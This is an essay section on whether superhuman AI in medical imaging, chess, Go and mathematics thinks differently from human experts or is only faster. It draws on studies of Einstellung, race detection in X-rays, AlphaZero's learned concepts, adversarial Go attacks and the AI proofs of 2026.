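Strong chess players often settle for a familiar checkmate when a shorter one is available. *Why good thoughts block better ones* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) tracked players' eyes to find out why. The players soon saw a familiar mate in five moves and said they were looking for something quicker. But their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the first mate, and they missed a mate in three.

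*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, by the same researchers, gives figures for players of different strengths. When the researchers moved one piece so that the familiar mate no longer worked, every strong player found the shorter mate.

| Players | Found the shorter mate, familiar mate available | Found the shorter mate, familiar mate removed |
|---|---|---|
| International masters | 50% | 100% |
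| Masters | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 0% | 100% |
| Class A players | not tested | 63% |
| Class B players | not tested | 13% |

With the familiar mate on the board, masters did about as well as class B players did without it. Class B players are rated about 600 Elo points lower and would expect to score only about 3% against a master. Trying the first version also seemed to slow players down on the second, which they solved in 78 seconds, compared with 37 seconds for similar players who had not tried the first.

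### Race in an X-ray

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest case of a machine seeing what experts do not. The team trained neural networks to predict, from medical images alone, whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. Radiologists generally believe this is almost impossible. The networks had an AUC of 0.91 or higher on chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied none of the training images. On mammograms, where they only had to distinguish Black from White patients, they reached 0.81.

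Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find out what the networks were using. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and the diseases recorded for each patient gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body shape together gave 0.65. Hiding the brightest parts of the image, such as bone, made little difference, and the networks usually did almost as well with one ninth of the picture as with all of it. When the researchers filtered out the broad shapes and kept only fine detail, the networks still did well, even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the image was an X-ray.

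A network can also predict sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported an AUC of 0.97 for this in 2018. Eye doctors had not known that the photographs revealed a person's sex.

These networks appear to be better in kind in at least one sense, because experts could not explain the race result even after studying it. It is less clear whether people could learn to do the same. Gichoya and colleagues did not try to train radiologists, who have no reason to guess a patient's race at work and so get no feedback on such guesses. One of the networks learned from about 137,000 labelled X-rays. A person who spent ten seconds on each, including checking the answer, would finish in about 380 hours, or less than ten working weeks.

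The extra-time test allows years of learning, so those ten weeks would be a fair trial. If radiologists learned to recognise race, the networks' advantage would come from training that nobody had thought to give people. If radiologists were still guessing after the ten weeks, that would be much stronger evidence of a difference in kind. Looking longer at a single X-ray without feedback cannot settle the question.

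### Are these signals shortcuts?

A sceptic might reply that the networks have found a shortcut, a clue that goes with the right answer in the training images but has nothing to do with the patient's body. This has happened before in medical AI. *Artificial superintelligence alignment in healthcare* describes pneumonia detectors that did far better on X-rays from their own hospital system than on those from another. A detector could get such results by learning to recognise X-rays from a hospital that treats a lot of pneumonia.

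The race networks passed that test, since they worked on images from other hospitals. They also worked when Gichoya and colleagues trained them on images from a single hospital and a single type of machine. But some results fit the sceptic's view better. When the researchers balanced diseases across the racial groups in the training data, the AUC fell to 0.75, although a smaller training set could also have caused the drop. An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues, with X-rays from 1,296 patients, reached only 0.66. William Lotter showed in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) that the way technicians take and process an X-ray affects a network's prediction of race, so at least part of the signal may come from how hospitals make the images.

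A signal can also be real but useless to a doctor. Doctors don't need an X-ray to learn a patient's race, or a retinal photograph to learn their sex. Networks have also used retinal photographs to predict high blood pressure and smoking, which could be more useful.

A useless signal can do harm if a diagnostic program relies on it. Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier work in which X-ray programs wrongly labelled Black and female patients as healthy more often than White and male patients. They suspect that the programs' ability to recognise race contributes to such errors, though their experiments did not test this. A radiologist who checked a program's answer against the image could not see that race had affected the answer.

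The sceptic's reply weakens the race result as evidence of medical skill, because detecting differences between hospitals' X-ray machines does not make a network better at medicine. But such a network is still responding to something in the image that experts do not notice.

### A trial with 106,000 women

Breast screening in Sweden provides much better evidence that image-reading AI is useful to patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. For the other half, a program first scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of these mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

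Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Doctors diagnosed the remaining cancers between screenings. These interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, though the difference could have been due to chance. Interim results had also shown that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

These percentages mean that for every 100 cancers in the ordinary group, 74 were found at screening and 26 between screenings. In the AI group, which was about the same size, roughly 95 were found at screening and 23 between screenings. Screening with AI found about 21 more cancers but prevented only about three from appearing before the next round. Many of the other 18 or so would probably have been found later, and some might never have caused harm.

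The trial compared two ways of organising screening, so it gives little evidence about how the program detects cancer. The program may have recognised signs that radiologists don't know about. It may also have pointed to ordinary signs that a tired radiologist would have missed, or led radiologists to take more care with images it had scored as risky. Radiologists still decided which women to call back, so in most of the extra cases they must have been able to see something suspicious, at least once the program had drawn their attention to it. In that respect, these cancers differ from the race signal.

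Two radiologists read every mammogram in the ordinary group, so it had some extra human time, and it still found fewer cancers. But the extra-time test allows far more than a second quick reading. The radiologists did not get an hour with each image, or months of practice on the kinds of cancer they tend to miss.

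## Do superhuman chess and Go programs play like faster grandmasters?

Games allow a cleaner comparison than X-rays because researchers can limit how many positions a chess program examines, or stop it from looking ahead at all, and then measure how well it plays. If these programs were only faster grandmasters, they should play no better than a grandmaster once they lose their speed advantage.

### Two routes past the world champion

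IBM's Deep Blue became the first program to win a match against a reigning world chess champion when it beat Kasparov in 1997. It judged positions with a formula that people had written. IBM said Deep Blue could examine up to 200 million positions per second, and Kasparov up to three.

Stockfish, the champion program of 2016, worked similarly. Its formula added up points for material, pawn structure, king safety and other human-chosen features (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). The formula was reliable only in quiet positions, so if a capture was pending, the program played out the exchange before applying it. Otherwise, a side that had just taken a queen would seem to be winning even if it was about to lose its own.

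AlphaZero evaluated positions with a self-taught neural network instead of a formula, and it concentrated its search on the most promising moves. In an early 100-game match against Stockfish, played at one minute per move, it won 28 games and drew 72.

The last column of the table shows how long a person examining three positions per second without a break would need to examine as many as each program does in a minute.

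| Player | Positions per second | Positions in a minute | Time for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasparov | up to 3 | 180 | 1 minute |
| AlphaZero (2017) | 80,000 | 4.8 million | 19 days |
| Stockfish (2016) | 70 million | 4.2 billion | 44 years |
| Deep Blue (1997) | up to 200 million | 12 billion | 127 years |

Among the three programs, the fewer positions a program searched per second, the stronger it was. Searching fewer positions did not mean doing less computation, because AlphaZero ran on four specialised chips and did far more arithmetic on each position than Stockfish.

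The two routes have since partly merged. Stockfish 17 still relies on fast alpha-beta search but now also uses a neural network to judge positions, according to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025). *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method. Stockfish has therefore regained the lead since adding a neural network, with an expected score of about 77% against Leela. These ratings come from games between programs and are not comparable with a grandmaster's.

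### Grandmaster play without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built a chess program that does no explicit search. They took positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish spend a twentieth of a second scoring each legal move in every position. Producing all 15.3 billion scores would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the scores. To choose a move, the program rates each legal move once and plays the highest-rated one.

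The program reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memorization cannot explain this, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. It also solved 95.4% of a set of puzzles, and only 1.33% of their starting positions had appeared in training.

However, blitz games against humans overstate the program's strength, because a short time limit takes away most of a human opponent's search without hindering the program. Against other programs on Lichess, its rating was only 2299. In a sense, the program also still relies on search, because Stockfish searched in advance and training compressed the results into the network. A master's first impressions similarly draw on years of earlier calculation.

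Ruoss and colleagues also tested AlphaZero and Leela with and without search. In their tournament, the new transformer again had a rating of 2299.

| Program | Network's move probabilities alone | Network's position scores alone | Search of 400 positions per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Even a small search of 400 positions adds between 440 and 693 Elo points. By IBM's estimate, Kasparov could have searched that many in a little over two minutes, so a human can do this amount of search. With that much search, AlphaZero's expected score against the transformer is about 73% and Leela's is about 96%, although the transformer already plays blitz at grandmaster level.

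That chain of comparisons is rough because it combines ratings from people and programs at different speeds, but it suggests that Leela could beat the best human players without examining more positions than they do. Its advantage during the game would then be better judgement, which it gained through very fast practice beforehand.

### Looking ahead inside the network

A program without explicit search may still look ahead. Leela's network passes each position through 15 layers of calculation before it gives a probability for every move. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, searched those layers for traces of future moves. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not.

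For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as removing a pawn, that strongly affected the network's choice. They then ran the network on the original board but replaced its internal numbers for one square with those from the changed board. Most squares made little difference, but the square the player would move to next, after the opponent's reply, was one that mattered a lot. Replacing the numbers for that square in a middle layer was enough, on average, to cut a 50% probability for the correct first move to 13%.

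The researchers also found a component that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the immediate one. When they set one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, the effect was similarly large in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple formula could also predict the player's move after next from the network's internal numbers with 92% accuracy.

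Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both sides' moves, though they were faint by then. The network also keeps track of more than one line of play. When there were two good lines and Cruz disrupted the network's processing of the squares in one, the network often chose the other.

A chess network can find the right move in an earlier layer and still play a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. The researchers collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right move but the final answer was wrong. About 87% of these involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Yet in 97% of them, the part of the network that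 scores positions rated the right move above the one it played. When the researchers adjusted the network to favour safe play less, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

Strong human players also miss the best move when a more familiar one is available, but they seem not to find it at all, whereas the network finds it and then discards it.

A newer Leela network has a similar fault. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position in which White can give checkmate in one move. The network gives that move a probability of 28.8% and another capture 35.8%. The paper traces the error to features that put too much weight on defence around a pawn on g2. Most club players would see the mate, although Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, overlooked a mate in one against a computer in 2006. In normal play, Leela's search would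 correct the mistake immediately, because it would find the mate by looking one move ahead.

### What AlphaZero shares with people

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so any chess ideas it shares with people must come from the game itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for such ideas in its network. For each idea, such as king safety, they used a program that scores any position on it, then fitted a simple formula to predict that score from the network's internal numbers. If the formula also works on new positions, the network must contain information closely related to the idea.

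Many ideas passed the test. The formula for Stockfish's overall assessment of a position accounted for more than 75% of the variance in that assessment, and other formulas predicted whether a queen could be captured or checkmate was threatened. The relative values AlphaZero placed on the pieces were close to the ones beginners learn. It also learned in a familiar order, with material first and king safety and mobility later. Kramnik, a co-author, compared games between successive versions before he saw any of these measurements. He too described an early version that misjudged material and later ones that improved at king safety.

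Other results do not match human chess. The formulas failed for some ideas, especially ones about pawns, such as how many stand on squares of the same colour as a bishop. AlphaZero may still represent these ideas in ways that simple formulas cannot capture. The history of openings shows a clearer difference. In recorded games before 1800, White almost always began by pushing the king's pawn two squares. As players added alternatives over the centuries, the variety of first moves grew from the equivalent of 1.3 equally likely choices to 3.7. AlphaZero began with all 20 legal moves equally likely and narrowed them down to the equivalent of seven or eight.

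Learned judgement can also make programs play more like people. In a fortress, the weaker side sets up a defence that the stronger side can never break. Extra search often does little to reveal this, because the stronger side makes no progress however many moves it plays, but grandmasters recognise many fortresses on sight. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an example in which a network correctly judges a fortress to be a draw and finds the only move that keeps the draw.

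### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas that AlphaZero used and people lacked. They started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. An idea that explains why two such strong versions chose differently is unlikely to be elementary.

In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it rejected. The network represents every position along the way as a list of numbers, *z*. The researchers looked for another list of the same length, *v*, that satisfied

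*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ comes from the preferred line and *z*⁻ from a rejected one. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Many lists would satisfy this, so the researchers took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero. The result is called a concept vector. It acts as a score for some quality that the preferred line has more of, though at this stage nobody knows what the quality is. Reversing the inequality finds qualities that the preferred line avoids.

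Many of these vectors capture something people already know, or fit only a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore checked whether each idea was teachable. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that strongly illustrated the idea. Before training, this version agreed with the final one on fewer than a fifth of such positions. They kept an idea only if the training helped on new positions of the same kind, and helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the vectors.

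The researchers then filtered the concept vectors for novelty. They fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and extracted the basic patterns of activity in each set. They kept a vector only if they could rebuild it more accurately from the patterns for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors. Of every 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

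Four grandmasters then tried to learn the surviving ideas: Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh, who became world champion the following year. They first solved puzzles in which the correct answer was AlphaZero's move, then studied AlphaZero's answers and main lines of calculation, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. The paper gives the scores as percentages without naming the players, and the numbers of puzzles below are calculated from those percentages.

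| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the cover around Black's king, which in one line of play makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen. The grandmaster called the move "clever" after seeing the explanation. On other puzzles about the same idea, the grandmaster's score rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

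Together, the grandmasters improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. That is more than luck would usually produce, but the study had no control group of similar players who tried the same puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's answers. The four may have warmed up or become more willing to choose strange moves, and the final puzzles may have been easier. The scores may also understate what they learned, because in the last round they often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then played something else, which counted as wrong.

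The novelty filter is also limited because it compares AlphaZero's games with only a sample of human games, so it cannot establish that no person ever had the idea. The grandmasters' comments are more persuasive. They called some of the moves new or unnatural but could explain afterwards why those moves worked, so at least these ideas were harder for an expert to find than to understand.

### Move 37

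Professional Go has provided a much larger experiment of this kind. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero that had first learned from human games, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it played a stone on the fifth line from the edge, higher than players thought sensible at that stage. AlphaGo's network for predicting human moves put the probability of a human playing there at about one in 10,000, but its search chose the move anyway. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo won that game and the match, 4–1.

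*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), by Shin, Kim and colleagues, opens with Lee's later remark that AlphaGo had made him "question human creativity". The study covers 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. Shin and colleagues judged each move by using KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after KataGo's best move.

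The quality of professional Go play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier. The first new move in a game had been worse than other moves by an average of 0.61 points on one study's index, but the difference fell to 0.09 after the programs appeared.

Players could have achieved some of this improvement by memorising the programs' moves, but they must also have absorbed some of the reasoning. Move quality rose even among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and among moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game has left known sequences.

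During the long flat stretch before 2016, a whole profession with two generations to study the game did not find these improvements. Players then picked up many of them within a few years of having programs to learn from. The extra-time test does not allow help from an AI of the same strength, so this later progress doesn't count as catching up. The evidence is somewhat circular because it relies on KataGo's evaluations, which may share the programs' mistakes as well as their insights.

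### A trick that beats superhuman Go programs

KataGo makes serious mistakes. Tony Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), trained a program that exploits a weakness in how KataGo handles groups of stones that form a loop. In Go, a player captures a group by surrounding it. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then gradually encloses the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save.

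The trick can work even when KataGo searches 10 million positions per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues adapted the attack and still won 65% of games against the December 2023 version and 56% against the May 2024 version, with the latter examining about 65,000 positions per move. They describe the new shapes as "all easy for a human to navigate correctly".

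Any strong human player who could examine 10 million positions would see the capture coming and save the ring. KataGo probably fails because the network that misevaluates the ring also guides the search, steering it away from the lines that would reveal the danger. This is good evidence that KataGo evaluates positions differently from people, though in this case its method is worse.

### What would a grandmaster need to catch up?

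Handicap games show roughly how far ahead chess programs are. In 2016 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top players, played four games against the program Komodo with a different head start each time, such as an extra pawn, and lost 2½–1½. A knight was still too large a handicap for Komodo in 2020, when the grandmaster David Smerdon beat it 5–1. Masters now lose even to programs that start more than two pawns down. These games don't show whether the programs are ahead because of speed or better understanding, since either could make up for a missing pawn.

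The effect of thinking time is better evidence of where the programs' strength comes from. Silver and colleagues varied the time per move and found that AlphaZero's rating rose more with extra time than Stockfish's did. This is consistent with the idea that extra time helps a player more if it chooses well what to examine, though the many draws at this level compress the ratings.

The best estimate of how much people gain from extra time comes from Kasparov's matches against whole teams. If each sixfold increase in time is worth 100 points, as those matches suggest, a grandmaster 800 points behind a program would need nearly ten years per move to match it, and would fail the extra-time test by a wide margin. But if each sixfold increase were worth 200 points, a 40-move game would take only about 15 months of full-time work. Nobody has measured how much a grandmaster gains from spending weeks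 on a single move with a board and notes, so this calculation is inconclusive.

For the older programs, counting positions shows more firmly that the difference in method is one of speed, though it is too large for anyone to make up in a working life. A person could apply the 2016 Stockfish's formula by hand and understand each step, but would need 44 years to work out a single move that the program finds in a minute.

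AlphaZero's 4.8 million positions per move are closer to human reach. A person examining three positions per second could get through enough for a 40-move game in about nine years of full-time work. But to play as well as AlphaZero, the person would also have to choose and judge those positions as well as its network does. The grandmasters in Schut's study learned a few of AlphaZero's ideas only after seeing its answers, and a player working alone would have to discover all of its ideas.

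## Are the AI proofs of 2026 human mathematics done faster?

Mathematicians can read an AI's proof and judge whether people could have had the same ideas, because a proof includes its reasoning. A chess engine gives only its moves, so a grandmaster has to work out the reasons for them. In 2026 AI settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and experts have since read several of the proofs closely.

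### A disproof that people could have found

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives a little more than *n* pairs, and Erdős believed that no arrangement could do much better. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this in a single attempt, showing that some arrangements have at least *n*^(1+ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed number greater than zero.

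In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) simplified the argument, and each of the nine mathematicians added comments. In their worked example, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so the formula guarantees 2*n* pairs only when *n* has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Nobody could have noticed an effect this small by having a computer try arrangements of points.

The points of the grid correspond to the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with numbers from larger systems called number fields, and used larger and larger fields to get more points. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that people would naturally generalise the grid by choosing one number field and taking more and more of its numbers. This gives the same result as Erdős's grid whichever field they choose, so they might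 have seen no sign that the choice matters and given up before trying a sequence of larger fields.

Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample himself. He thought of using ever larger fields, but found the idea "very scary" because such attempts are hard to think through and often fail. He suspects AI has an advantage here because it can keep going longer without getting overwhelmed.

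Thomas Bloom says that to find the proof, a person would have needed to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove something Erdős believed, persist with other number fields, and know enough advanced number theory to see that existing theorems would complete the proof. Many mathematicians met one or two of these conditions, but hardly anyone met all four. Arul Shankar considers the proof very "human", though extremely ingenious.

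Melanie Matchett Wood comes close to applying the extra-time test. She believes that if a group with the same expertise as the nine had looked for a counterexample, it would have found one in about the time the nine spent reading and thinking about the AI's. If she is right, the AI's advantage was speed. But her imagined group already knows to look for a counterexample, and before May almost nobody thought there was one. Tsimerman also warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

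### Old ideas in a new combination

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. Near a large number *x*, about one whole number in ln *x* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/ln *x* for every whole number *x* from 2 to *n* gives an estimate of the number of primes up to *n*, and the hypothesis implies that this estimate is never wrong by much more than √*n*. Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, whose zeros determine the size of the errors. In this form, the hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line.

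In October OpenAI released a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes it as showing that these zeros are at most 3/8 away from the line. This limits the error to roughly *n*^(1/2 + 3/8), or *n*^(7/8). For the primes below 10²⁴, of which there are about 1.8 × 10²², the full hypothesis puts the estimate within about 10¹² of the true number, and the weaker one within about 10²¹. The weaker limit is much looser, but nobody had previously proved one of the form *n*^*c* with *c* less than 1.

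The AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis needed no new concepts, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), although number theorists had long expected that such a proof would. Experts had already worked through the argument when the article appeared, 13 days after the proof's release. One of them, Alexander Dunn, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Dunn and another of the experts, Maksym Radziwiłł, had pioneered some of the techniques it used.

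Experts could therefore follow this proof and knew its ingredients, but we still cannot tell how long they would have taken to find it. Although Dunn and Radziwiłł had not seen the combination, their techniques are much newer than the problem, so mathematicians had had far less than 160 years to combine them.

An AI that has read the literature of every field is well placed to find combinations across fields. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador compared five proofs written in Lean, two that people found with AI and three they found without it. The later of the two AI proofs, which proved the full Riemann hypothesis, was the broadest. It drew on 12 of 35 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. These figures are rough because Zador is not a mathematician and used software to sort the steps into fields by file name and similar clues.

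Few people could master 12 fields in a lifetime. A team of 12 specialists could cover them, though that is a large team for pure mathematics. The main problem would be that nobody could know beforehand which specialists to invite.

### "Some alien craziness"

OpenAI's October release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns puzzles with many unknowns, each with one of *k* possible values. Every clue links two unknowns and matches their values one to one, so knowing either value gives you the other. If all the clues can be true together, the puzzle is easy, because you can guess one value and follow the clues from there. The conjecture is that, for large enough *k*, it is hard to tell whether 99% of the clues can be true together or at most 1% can, as hard as a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

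Proofs in this area often rely on codes, which write down a value in a very long and repetitive way so that someone can check it by reading only a few symbols. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for many years, and the AI's code was not one of the standard ones she knew. Within a day of the release, she wrote to Aaronson describing "a completely new bizarre code" with a "crazy recursive construction", which she summed up as "some alien craziness" (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

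This is better evidence of a difference in method than anything experts said about the unit distance or quasi-Riemann proofs. But it was a first impression, and some of the strangeness may come from the writing. Moshkovitz could not read the paper without help from an AI, partly because many citations were irrelevant and related claims were scattered throughout. She also thought another proof might use a more natural code. Aaronson wrote at the time that apparently no one had understood more than a few of the October proofs, if any. The quasi-Riemann proof was among them, and experts found familiar ideas in it within two weeks. To judge the Unique Games proof properly, experts would first need to rewrite it carefully, as Alon and colleagues did for the unit distance problem.

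People were also getting closer to the conjecture on their own. Dor Minzer of MIT had worked on related problems for seven years, and with his students Fei Yumiao and Wang Shuo he had proved a weaker result, the 4-to-1 games conjecture. In September, Minzer heard that OpenAI might have a proof of the full conjecture, and the three rushed out a 95-page paper in three days, according to the Chinese site 虎嗅网's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). Their proof also used a new code, so human experts in this field do invent codes, even if they would not have invented the one in the AI proof. Since the weaker result took seven years, people could plausibly have proved the full conjecture within a working life, unless the last step was much harder than the earlier ones.

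### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the full Riemann hypothesis. It was 17,374,215 lines of Lean and came with a four-page note. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) reports that Alpöge admitted in the note that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument.

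No one could read 17 million lines of code, but most of them turned out to be unnecessary. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, released a version about 150 times shorter, with 112,827 lines, of which about 76,000 are code. Alpöge had already admitted that the length was partly a joke, writing "I find big number extremely hilarious" (reported in Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

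Even a proof that people found can be very long in Lean. In September Claude translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into more than 13 million lines. The two 1995 papers by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor that completed the original proof take up 129 pages. The Lean version is longer partly because it also has to prove the earlier results that the papers rely on. Still, the comparison shows that a proof's length in Lean is a poor measure of how deep or unfamiliar its argument is.

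Depth is harder to measure. In his comments on the unit distance problem, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers suggests asking how many hints experts would need to reconstruct a proof. Suppose that *k* yes-or-no hints would be enough. Experts without the hints could still try all 2^*k* combinations, so Gowers takes the difficulty to be something like

2^*k* + *t*,

where *t* is the time needed to reconstruct the proof from the hints. If each combination takes a day to try, a working life of 10,000 days is long enough to do without about 13 hints. A mathematician who thought 1,000 times faster could do without about 23. All that speed replaces only ten hints, because each extra hint doubles the number of combinations. A mathematician of ordinary speed who knew the right answer to ten of the yes-or-no questions would gain just as much.

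Gowers guesses that the unit distance disproof needed few hints. One would have been to look for a counterexample, an especially valuable hint because so few people expected one to exist. He suspects that a famous 2010 proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz, on a closely related problem, would have needed quite a few more. People found that proof without AI, so depth, measured by the number of hints needed, is not a sign of a non-human mind.

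For the Riemann proof, experts are still working out what the hints would be. Alpöge wanted to adapt a known method from a simpler version of the problem, and he credits Claude with a decisive choice, the length of a certain chain of steps. By the day after the release, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had written a 164-page guide, which grew to 265 pages a day later. The guide reduces the central inequality to 13 statements that it does not prove. On 24 November three other mathematicians proposed an open collaboration to write a proof that people can read. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof. Aaronson expects mathematicians will probably need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

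A human may also have proved the hypothesis. Landymore mentions a mathematician who had worked on it for more than a decade and released a paper of under 1,000 pages early because of Anthropic's announcement. If the paper is correct, one person matched the AI's result in much less than a working life, and the AI's advantage on this problem was speed.

### Two proofs on the same day

Three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic and OpenAI released, about four hours apart, separate proofs that VP and VNP are different. The problem compares the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. If the rows are *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 20-by-20 table, both formulas have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. A shortcut gives the determinant in fewer than 3,000 multiplications, but the best known method for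 the permanent needs about a million (2²⁰) steps.

In the 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) calls the proof of this conjecture the year's most important result in the field so far. Anthropic's version shows that any method built from additions and multiplications needs at least about e^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) of them to compute the permanent of a table with *n* rows, where *c* is a positive constant. OpenAI's version has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually outgrow any fixed power of *n*, such as *n*⁵, which equals e^(5 log *n*).

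Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that the two arguments look alike, though he had only begun to understand them. Both first compress the problem in a highly non-trivial way and end with diagonalization, which means constructing something that differs from every item on a list in at least one place. Aaronson calls diagonalization "the oldest trick in the book". Neither proof uses the elaborate programme that mathematicians had developed to attack the question.

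Opinions differ on how new the rest is. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), citing *New Scientist*, reports that Tom Gur of Cambridge thinks the advance goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before. But if two companies' systems arrived at similar arguments, those arguments may be fairly close to ideas already in the literature. The similarity could also arise because both systems learned from the same papers and developed the same habits, which might not be human ones.

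### Where was the flood?

In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) argued in August that AI was not yet better than all mathematicians at every part of mathematics. OpenAI had just announced solutions to ten major problems. Gowers found the solutions extraordinarily impressive, but AI works much faster than people, so if it had also been better at everything, he would have expected "much more of a flood of results".

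He also noticed that almost all of the most famous successes were counterexamples, which would suit a system whose main strength was speed. In May he had been relieved that the unit distance result was a disproof, because he could imagine a computer trying lots of things and getting lucky without any deep insight. A proof of the conjecture would have seemed to need a major new idea.

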